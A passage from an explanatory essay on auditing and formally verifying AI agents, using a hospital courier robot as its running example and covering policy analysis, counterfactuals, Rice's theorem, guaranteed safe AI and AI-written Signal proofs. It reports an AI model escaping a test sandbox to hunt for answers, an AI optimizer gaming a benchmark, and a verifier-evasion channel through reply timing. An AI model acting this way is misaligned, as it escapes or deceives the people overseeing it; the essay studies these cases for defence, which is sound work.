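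The review also describes Agent-C, which had a better outcome on airline and shop tasks. It steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The evidence for full compliance has the same Very Low rating, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss in task completion caused by enforcement depends on what the agent can do next. If the hospital's monitor blocks the courier from entering an occupied corridor, it should give the reason and name a permitted alternative, such as waiting or calling a porter.

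## Auditing a specification and its decisions

A monitor's log records what an agent tried to do and which attempts the monitor refused. With the log and the specification, an auditor can ask whether the specification was right and whether the agent followed it. A proof that a property follows from the specification doesn't establish either, because it stays valid even if the hospital wrote down the wrong rule or installed last month's version of the program.

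A practical order for an audit is:

1. Collect the versions of the specification, the agent program and the monitor's rules that were in force at the time, including all the numbers.
2. Trace each rule to the person who approved it and each number to the data or judgment behind it.
3. Check the rules against one another and compare them with the last approved version.
4. Vary the uncertain numbers and note where the best strategy changes.
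5. Replay the logged decisions and list every action that the specification does not allow.
6. Read back individual decisions, starting with accidents and surprises.
7. For each accident, work out which changes would have prevented it.

If the replay shows a forbidden action, the agent broke the specification. If it shows none and the staff still object to what happened, the specification needs correcting.

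### Comparing two sets of rules

A small edit that seems to tighten a rule can loosen it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in Cedar, the access-control language Amazon developed. A shop's agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. If someone narrows the exception to limited editions in orders of more than 200 items, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

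Cedar's analysis tool turns both versions into formulas and looks for a request that they treat differently. Here q is the quantity and L means "limited edition":

```
old rule allows:   q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
new rule allows:   q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)
only new allows:   q ≥ 50 ∧ L ∧ q ≤ 200         possible, e.g. q = 73
only old allows:   q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L ∧ L ∧ q > 200    impossible
```

The tool reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit did not change. Both results hold for every possible request. The comparison is decidable, partly because Cedar has no loops and no operations that change stored data.

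The tool also finds rules that can never apply, such as one for customers who are both "gold" and "platinum". It can also find permissions that a ban cancels out. In an AWS example, one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100 and another forbids them refunds below $500. The permission has no effect because bans always override permissions in Cedar.

AWS Greenlight, in preview in December 2026, extends this type of review. AWS's Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, describes a service that uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set limits. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures and logs, and Greenlight flags conflicting rules. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.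 For example, if a hospital proposed a ban on sending any files to outside recipients, the recorded calls would show that the ban also stops the weekly order to the supplier. But recorded calls cannot show what the agent would have tried next after a refusal.

The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that Greenlight also searches possible orders of tool calls and that its rules can depend on earlier events in a task. This lets it find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Dickson also describes limits stated in AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that tool outputs are correct, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling, and some checks end without a conclusion. He adds that a mathematical proof that the rules are consistent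 does not show that they are right.

There is little independent evidence about either product. Dickson's remarks are an analyst's assessment, and nobody outside AWS appears to have published a test. AWS says that Cedar's analysis significantly improves the accuracy of rules drafted by a language model, but gives no figures.

### How firmly is the best strategy best?

In KU Leuven's umbrella program, the best strategy is to take only the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 43, against 42 for taking nothing. A sensitivity audit measures how far each number can change before another strategy becomes best. If w is the probability of wind, taking only the umbrella has an expected utility of 58 − 30w, while taking nothing has 42 for any w. Taking nothing therefore becomes the best strategy when w exceeds 16/30, or about 0.533.

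The value of staying dry, D, can be treated in the same way, with the wind back at 0.5:

```
nothing:   0.7 D
umbrella:  0.85 D − 8
raincoat:  D − 20
```

The upper two are equal at D = 8 / 0.15 = 53.3, and the lower two at D = 12 / 0.15 = 80. Taking nothing is therefore best below 53.3, the umbrella between 53.3 and 80, and the raincoat above 80. These are the limits for five of the program's numbers, changing one at a time:

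| Number | In the program | Umbrella is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of wind | 0.5 | below 0.533 |
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | between 0.2 and 0.36 |
| Value of staying dry | 60 | between 53.3 and 80 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella | 2 | below 3 |
| Cost of a broken umbrella | 40 | below 46.7 |

The solver's result is correct for the program's numbers, but the auditor must check whether those numbers are accurate enough to support the decision. Suppose the 0.5 for wind comes from 100 days of records, 50 of them windy. The 95% margin of error is about 0.1 either way, so the true value could be on either side of 0.533. Reducing the margin to 0.033 would take about 865 days of records.

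That much measurement may not be worthwhile. If the true probability of wind is 0.6, taking the umbrella instead of nothing loses only two points. An auditor should therefore record the possible loss next to each threshold. The value of staying dry is a judgment and cannot be determined from weather records, but the threshold makes it easier to ask about. The owner may not know whether staying dry is worth exactly 60, but may be sure it is worth more than 54.

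Changing one number at a time can also miss combinations that alter the decision. Taking the umbrella is still best if the probability of wind alone rises to 0.52, or if the probability of rain alone falls to 0.24. If both change, taking nothing is better, with an expected utility of 45.6 compared with 45.52 for the umbrella.

### Reading a decision back

A logic program's decisions have a natural explanation, the proof tree, which shows the rules and facts that led to a conclusion. Suppose the monitor for the hospital's paperwork agent refuses call 7, which would send a copy of a patient file to an outside company:

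```
deny(7)
├── call(7, send_file, summary, acme)    from the call log
├── sensitive(summary)
│   ├── copied(patients, summary)        from the call log
│   └── sensitive(patients)              from the records office
└── external(acme)                       from the supplier list
```

An auditor can find out why a decision was made by reading the tree down from its top. Every branch ends in a fact with a source, so the auditor knows whom to ask. For instance, if Acme runs the hospital's own archive, the mistake is in the supplier list.

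"Why not?" is harder to answer because a conclusion that the program did not reach has no proof tree. The auditor has to find a failed condition in every rule that could have produced it. Suppose the monitor allowed call 8, which sent out a list of patients. Only one rule can refuse a call, and the recipient was external, so the rule must have failed at `sensitive` because the file had no label and the log had no record of anyone copying it from a sensitive file. The agent might have typed the list into a new file, which the rules do not cover. Asking "Why not?" helps the auditor find missing facts and rules, which the closed-world assumption otherwise hides.

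A proof tree explains why the program drew a conclusion, which may differ from why something happened. In their 2026 work on rules as causes, Rückschloß and Weitkämper give the example of smokers, who tend to carry matches. A rule that infers smoking from matches can be useful, but its proof tree shows the matches as the reason for the smoking. They count a deduction as a causal explanation only if it goes from causes to effects.

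For a BDI agent, the auditor needs a log of beliefs, goals and plans as well as actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes how an algorithm can search such a log for the beliefs and goals behind an action. The courier's log might contain:

```
09:58  belief  ~in_use         source: corridor sensor
10:00  goal    on_ward(med)    source: nurse's request
10:00  plan    deliver         context: at(pharmacy), not holding
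10:01  goal    at(ward)        source: deliver
10:01  plan    use_corridor    context: at(pharmacy), ~in_use
10:01  action  cross           source: use_corridor
```

An auditor can trace `cross` back through its plan to the goal of reaching the ward, and from there to the nurse's request. The plan's context leads back to the belief that nobody was in the corridor, which came from a sensor reading taken three minutes earlier. If a porter was in the corridor at 10:01, the robot still followed its plans. The fault was in the specification, which set no limit on the age of a reading.

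Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates such answers automatically. His algorithm collects the goals that an action served, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the options that remained. In his example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from Ann's office or from a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

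- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card of some kind was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the agent is asked why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the full answer remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. Such contrastive answers leave out whatever the two options have in common and assume that the agent's earlier actions were correct. An auditor can't assume that, so the full answer is the better starting point.

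The auditor can also ask about actions that the agent has not tried. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run", in which a separate explainer has the agent evaluate an instruction without carrying it out. An inspector at a nuclear store could ask why a robot can't go to a certain point, and learn that the point is too close to a waste drum. They had not yet implemented the design when they wrote the paper, and most BDI interpreters would need changes to support it.

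### What a user study found

Winikoff tested his explanations in an online survey with 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Each participant read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

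Median trust in the two systems, on a five-point scale, was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Both differences were statistically significant. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from either of the other groups. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

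Some of these results are fragile. The difference in trust in the drone had a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Earlier evidence is also weak. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mention the agent's goal, but in the larger study those explanations were also longer.

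The bigger problem for an audit is that the systems in Winikoff's scenarios were trustworthy, so the study could not show whether an explanation helps people notice a bad decision. Lower confidence after a full explanation might even be useful if it makes an auditor look more closely.

### What would have prevented it?

Suppose the courier reports that it cannot deliver. To deliver, it needs a charged battery (probability 0.9) and either a free corridor (0.7) or a working lift (0.6). An auditor may want to know whether a new battery would have helped.

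Adding "the battery was charged" to the evidence doesn't answer this. It selects the cases in which the battery was fine and both routes were blocked, so the robot fails in all of them. Judea Pearl's method for such counterfactual questions has three steps:

1. Use the evidence to update the probability of each world.
2. In every world, make the battery charged and leave the other chance events as they were.
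3. Add up the probabilities of the worlds in which the robot can now deliver.

The worlds that fit the report have a total probability of 0.208. Those in which the battery is flat and at least one route is open account for 0.088 of this, so the probability that a new battery would have helped is 0.088 / 0.208 = 0.42. A working lift would have helped whenever the battery was charged, which has probability 0.108 / 0.208 = 0.52. The lift is therefore the more promising repair for failures like this one.

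To find what a change would do in general, the auditor uses an intervention, which leaves out the first step. With a charged battery, the robot can deliver with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. To force a derived statement to be true, the auditor deletes every rule with that statement as its head and adds the statement as a fact.

*"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) automates counterfactual queries for ProbLog. Its solver makes two copies of the rules, one for what happened and one for the counterfactual case, and both share the same chance events. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) rewrites a single copy instead, which cut inference time by about 35%. But a single copy has only one version of `can_deliver`, and the battery question needs two, one for the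 delivery that failed and one for the delivery that might have succeeded.

### Same probabilities, different causes

These answers depend on more than the program's probabilities. Suppose a warning light is linked to the corridor, and two programs describe it:

```
% Program A                    % Program B
0.4::in_use.                   0.36::light.
0.9::light :- in_use.          in_use :- light.
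                               0.0625::in_use :- \+ light.
```

Programs A and B both give a probability of 0.36 that the corridor is in use with the light on, 0.04 that it is in use with the light off, and 0.6 that it is free with the light off. We therefore can't distinguish the programs using records of the light and the corridor. If someone unscrews the bulb, the probability that the corridor is in use stays at 0.4 in program A but drops to 0.0625 in program B. A robot planning with program B could therefore break the light because the program predicts that doing so makes the corridor safer.

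A person who writes the rules can avoid this mistake, but a system that learns rules from data may not. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, work out when the data determine the direction of cause and effect. The basic clue is an effect with two causes that are not directly linked to each other. If porters and cleaners use the corridor independently, the presence of a porter does not change the probability that a cleaner is there. But if the corridor is known to be in use, ruling out a porter makes a cleaner more likely. Arrows in other directions would not produce this pattern. Further rules then use the known directions to infer those of neighboring links.

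The method can also use the assumption that the causal direction between any two relations is always the same. In a program about university departments, this assumption determined the direction of every link in a fragment where the basic clue determined only a few. The assumption fails when influence runs both ways over time, as when illness leads to immunity and immunity prevents illness. The method also requires every independence in the data to reflect the causal structure. Rules without exceptions can violate this requirement, which is a serious restriction for agent specifications because most of their rules are of this kind.

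Even with the right directions, counterfactual answers can differ. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?*, compare two programs about a patient:

```
% Program 1                        % Program 2
0.5::treatment.                    0.5::treatment.
0.5::recovery.                     0.5::recovery :- \+ treatment.
0.4::recovery :- treatment.        0.7::recovery :- treatment.
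```

In both programs, patients recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.5 if not, so even a perfect clinical trial could not distinguish them. But the programs differ on how likely it is that a patient who recovered without treatment would also have recovered with it. In program 1, the probability is 1, because whatever caused the recovery would still have worked. In program 2, it is 0.7, because treatment replaces that cause with another.

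Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that the probabilities and the directions together determine the program if its rules contain no negated causes and meet some technical conditions. Requiring this would exclude program 2, but only by assumption. An auditor who wants to blame an accident on a missing treatment or battery therefore needs evidence about how the causes work, such as a doctor's or engineer's account of the mechanism.

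## What a proof about an agent leaves open

Suppose the auditor finds the courier's program, rules and numbers in order, and a nurse then asks whether the robot can still drive into an occupied corridor. The model checker proved that the program never commands a crossing unless the agent believes the corridor is free. That is a fact about a program, and the nurse is asking about a building. Getting from one to the other takes two more statements:

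```
G (enters → commanded)           nothing else moves the robot into the corridor
G (commanded → believes_free)    proved by the model checker
G (believes_free → ¬in_use)      the belief is correct
-----------------------------
G (enters → ¬in_use)             what the hospital wants to rely on
```

The reasoning is valid, but it rests on five premises that can each fail while the proof stays correct.

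The formula being proved has to express what the hospital wants. Suppose the robot waits in the doorway whenever the corridor is in use, and nurses cannot get an emergency bed past it. The formula holds at every step, yet a patient is in danger. The English rule also omitted this case, so a more accurate translation into logic would not have helped.

The proof applies to a real robot only if the action theory is true. The theory treats a crossing as a single event, so the derivation places the command and the entry in the same step. A real robot might need three seconds to roll from its parking spot to the door, and a porter can step into the corridor in that time.

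The sensors have to report correctly. A laser scanner mounted at waist height misses a cleaner kneeling on the floor, so the robot believes the corridor is free and drives in.

The proof also applies only if the robot runs the program that the model checker examined. It doesn't cover a robot that a technician has left in a maintenance mode that skips the corridor check.

Finally, there must be no other route to the same effect. The charging software might drive the robot through the corridor to its dock without involving the agent. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a real failure of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a model on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems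 to look for the test's answers.

A failed premise doesn't always cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out. If each premise fails on at most 1% of days, then no more than 5% of days include a failure, even if the failures are correlated. A second scanner at ankle height might lower that figure, but a better proof can't. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring every important assumption as well as every requirement, because an assumption can fail before anything visibly goes wrong. The hospital could put a contact switch on the corridor door and compare its log with the agent's commands. A log entry with no matching command would show that the door can be operated without the agent, perhaps weeks before anyone gets hurt.

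### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. People sometimes dismiss all proofs about agents because they take this theorem to mean that nobody can decide what a program will do.

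The same argument works for a property of the courier's commands. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it can ever command a crossing into an occupied corridor. Take any program Q that has no access to the motors, and build a new program from it:

```
run Q; then command a crossing, whatever the sensors report
```

The new program can break the rule only if Q finishes. The checker would therefore determine whether any given Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which is unsolvable, so the checker can't exist.

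The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, which is what most verification consists of. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or that rejects some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. It doesn't apply to languages too restricted to express every program, such as Datalog or Cedar. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces formal verification for another such language, CEL, a small policy language without open-ended loops. The reason given is that an AI agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail on inputs they don't cover.

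A runtime monitor gives a guarantee even for a program that nobody understands. If Q can reach the motors only through a gate that forwards `cross` only when the sensor reports a free corridor, the combined program never commands a crossing without that report, whatever Q does.

The courier's onboard computer has finite memory and so finitely many states, which means that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it and a checker could in principle visit every state. But 300 bits of memory already give about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For real robots the obstacle is the number of states, and the usual remedy is to keep the part that needs a proof small.

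### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a gate of this kind for AI systems far more capable than a courier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, summarizes the design. A world model describes what each of the AI's outputs would cause. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier must show that an output meets the specification in the world model, possibly up to a stated probability, before the output can affect anything.

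Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out the threats directly. He also said that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools. Andrew Dickson made a similar case in writing. The defence quotes his view that any guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee about its software, but no guarantee that it would land safely.

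The point about neural networks is the easiest to answer. The proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the network, only its outputs.

The defence of the world model is that it can be sound without being exact. It may leave a quantity open as long as the true value always lies within the stated range. For the courier robot, the model could specify only that nobody in the corridor moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second, it covers at most 1 metre while braking, and a person covers at most 2. A robot that brakes whenever somebody is within 4 metres therefore stops before they can meet, so the proof doesn't require a prediction of where people will walk.

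The example also illustrates the critics' worry. A bed rolling at 4 metres per second covers 4 metres while the robot covers 1, so the two can collide. Raising the assumed top speed prevents this but enlarges the zone in which the robot has to stop, so it may hardly move in a busy corridor. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find assumptions that keep a system safe and still let it be useful. That seems too pessimistic for a slow machine with a brake. The doubt is much more plausible for a system whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers, and the defenders concede that chatbots are a poor fit.

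Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. The defence accepts that they may, but argues that short guarantees can be enough. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system with a simple backup. The verifier has to prove only that the backup could still take over in the next step or two, not that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. A language model could then steer the courier freely, as long as plain braking would still stop the robot in time.

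A clever system might also hide something harmful inside a correct answer. One proposed defence is to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the system could still send more through another route, by varying how long it takes to reply.

Hatfield-Dodds's best objection, in a comment on the defence, was that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. The defence names power grids, supply chains and research processes as suitable applications, and argues that securing such infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That may well be true, but it is a smaller claim than making the AI itself safe. He also wrote that monitoring a running system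 would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, which is less convincing because the guarantee depends on conditions that a monitor can check. Still, a guarantee that needs monitoring is weaker than the word suggests, and another commenter called the name a misnomer for that reason.

Much of the disagreement is about which property to prove, as in the argument over DNA synthesis machines. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested giving such machines formal safety guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which he thought would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. The defence proposes a more ambitious check, which is whether any of a virus's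 proteins could get it into a human cell. Omohundro's property is feasible to prove because it is about a machine, but the safety it provides depends entirely on the board's list. The cell-entry property is more directly related to harm, but it needs a model of biology that could be wrong or leave something out, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin.

When the defence appeared, ARIA, a British research funding agency, was paying researchers through its Safeguarded AI programme to develop a modelling language that can represent these kinds of uncertainty. Tegmark's recent work includes a project in a more closed domain. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops the proof checker Lean, reports that it is working with his Beneficial AI Foundation and the makers of the messaging app Signal on Signal Shot, an effort to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. Hatfield-Dodds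 said in his talk that he is broadly in favour of using AI to produce verified software, but that it doesn't replace work on AI safety.

### Where the gaps are small and where they are large

Krentsel and colleagues propose judging in advance how much a proof will be worth by looking at two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible want and what the written requirements state, as with the blocked emergency bed. The model gap is the difference between the environment that a verifier assumes and the real one. Examples are the slow start, the kneeling cleaner, the maintenance mode and the charging software. In their account, the model gap also includes the assumption that the deployed program matches the verified source.

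The evaluation gap is separate from the other two. It exists when a checker accepts a program that violates the written requirements in the assumed environment. A sound proof closes this gap, which tests leave open, but it doesn't close the other two.

One of their examples has both of the outer gaps. An AI optimizer had to speed up a database that stores values and returns them on request. Its program passed the tests with a reported throughput about six times the original, but it didn't store the values. The test data was predictable, so the program kept only the number used to generate the data and recalculated each value on request. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever a customer puts in, and the test environment contained no unpredictable data. The program would also have passed formal verification against the same requirements in the same environment.

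Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed in an open and changing world. People often recognize what they want only when they see a system do something else. A more detailed description of the world is still a model, and it may also be inaccurate. The system can also change the world it was designed for. Porters who learn that the courier always brakes may start cutting in front of it, which would make old records of how people use the corridor misleading.

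In bounded domains the position is much better. The assessments below follow Krentsel and colleagues, except for the bottom row, which applies their criteria to the courier:

| Task | Requirement gap | Model gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit numbers | None for the sum, (x + y) mod 256 | None for ideal circuits; timing, power and heat need their own models |
| Checking a formal mathematical proof | The formal statement may not match the informal conjecture | Practically none, because the formal system is the relevant world |
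| Designing a processor | Small where the instruction set defines the behaviour | Manufacturing variation, temperature and power use lie outside the digital model |
| Speeding up an existing program | Smaller, because the old program is a reference, bugs included | Depends on the platform and the workload |
| Carrying medicine through a hospital | Large, because staff, patients and visitors want different things | Large, because people, floors and equipment keep changing |

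Cryptographic software is another favourable case, since a published standard can supply the requirements. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that a proof is still useful because the shipped code contains bit manipulations and processor-specific optimizations, and rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard. The mistakes are in this code, which a proof can check against the standard.

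For an agent like the courier, the size of the gaps depends partly on where the designer puts the boundary. Both gaps are small for "The motors receive no drive command while the stop signal is on", which is about two wires and a small program. They are large for the property the hospital cares about, "The robot never injures anyone". The hospital can also narrow the model gap by changing the building. A door that stays locked to the robot whenever a sensor mat detects weight on the corridor floor would protect the kneeling cleaner, and the charging software couldn't bypass it. The hospital would then rely on a lock and a mat, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a model of how porters behave.

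### Does proof still cost too much?

The oldest practical objection to proofs is that they take too much work, and for a long time the evidence supported this. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the software library that implements Signal's encryption. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that AI agents had verified the library's core protections down to the machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the work took five people four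 weeks, and they wrote none of the proof by hand. That is about 0.4 person-years, roughly a fiftieth of the effort for seL4. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the two systems are very different and the figure leaves out the computing and the development of the agents.

In this method, people guide an agent that writes the security goals as formal specifications. A separate formal description sets out what each machine instruction does. Other agents then search for proofs without human help. Lean checks every proof against the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving something weaker. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's statement that human experts reviewed every specification.

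The proofs cover one-to-one chats, from the initial key exchange to the key changes with every message. One result is that earlier messages stay secret even if a key leaks later. The team also put two long-repaired flaws back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This check was valuable because a specification that accepted broken code would have been worthless. The current version had no new flaws in the parts they verified.

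Cheap as they were, these proofs rest on the same five premises as the courier's:

| Premise | In the Signal proofs |
|---|---|
| The formulas capture the intention | People have to trust about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions |
| The theory of actions is true | About 8,000 lines describe the processor; the basic cryptographic functions are assumed to work |
| The inputs are correct | Each person already has the other's genuine identity key |
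| The running code matches the verified code | The proofs apply to compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler |
| There is no other route | Leaks through timing or power use, and other secrets in memory, are out of scope |

The match between running and verified code is still incomplete. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the team verified a harness, a small program built around the library, rather than all of libsignal. The proofs also don't cover group chats or key-generation code. Even so, each premise is better supported than its counterpart in the hospital. For example, a processor's manual describes every instruction, while a corridor has no comparable description.

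It is too early to say that proof has become cheap for everyone. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis from May, still describes verified code as so expensive that companies rarely use it in production. In the same month, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reported that AI provers could complete correctness proofs for production cryptographic code. DeepMind, a leading laboratory using its own tools, produced its result six months later. Both successes are in cryptography, where the requirements are unusually clear, so a company that makes hospital robots shouldn't expect proofs to be as cheap yet.

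Still, cost is now a weak reason to omit a proof when the requirements are clear and the software is self-contained. Cheaper proofs also help ensure that the running code matches the verified code, since a supplier can verify the compiled program and repeat the proof after every update. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project, and one now exists for software, but there is nothing comparable for a world model of a physical place.

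Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in the modelling and the specification. That objection still applies to the Signal project. If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, the project's 26,000 trusted lines would take 260 hours, about a third of the 800 working hours that five people have in four weeks. As proving takes less work, reading becomes a larger share of the effort. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof about the wrong requirements "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". Skipping the reading is riskier than having no proof if people trust the result more because of the proof.

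Proofs that take little effort can make that reading easier, because a designer can check many questions about a draft specification, such as whether it guarantees that a bed can always leave the corridor within a minute, or whether the robot can wait in the doorway forever without breaking a rule. The prover's answers would have exposed the blocked doorway before the first delivery, provided somebody had thought to ask about beds. They would not have exposed the scanner's failure to detect the kneeling cleaner, because every proof assumes that the scanner detects people. Finding that fault requires testing the robot with a person on the floor in front of it.
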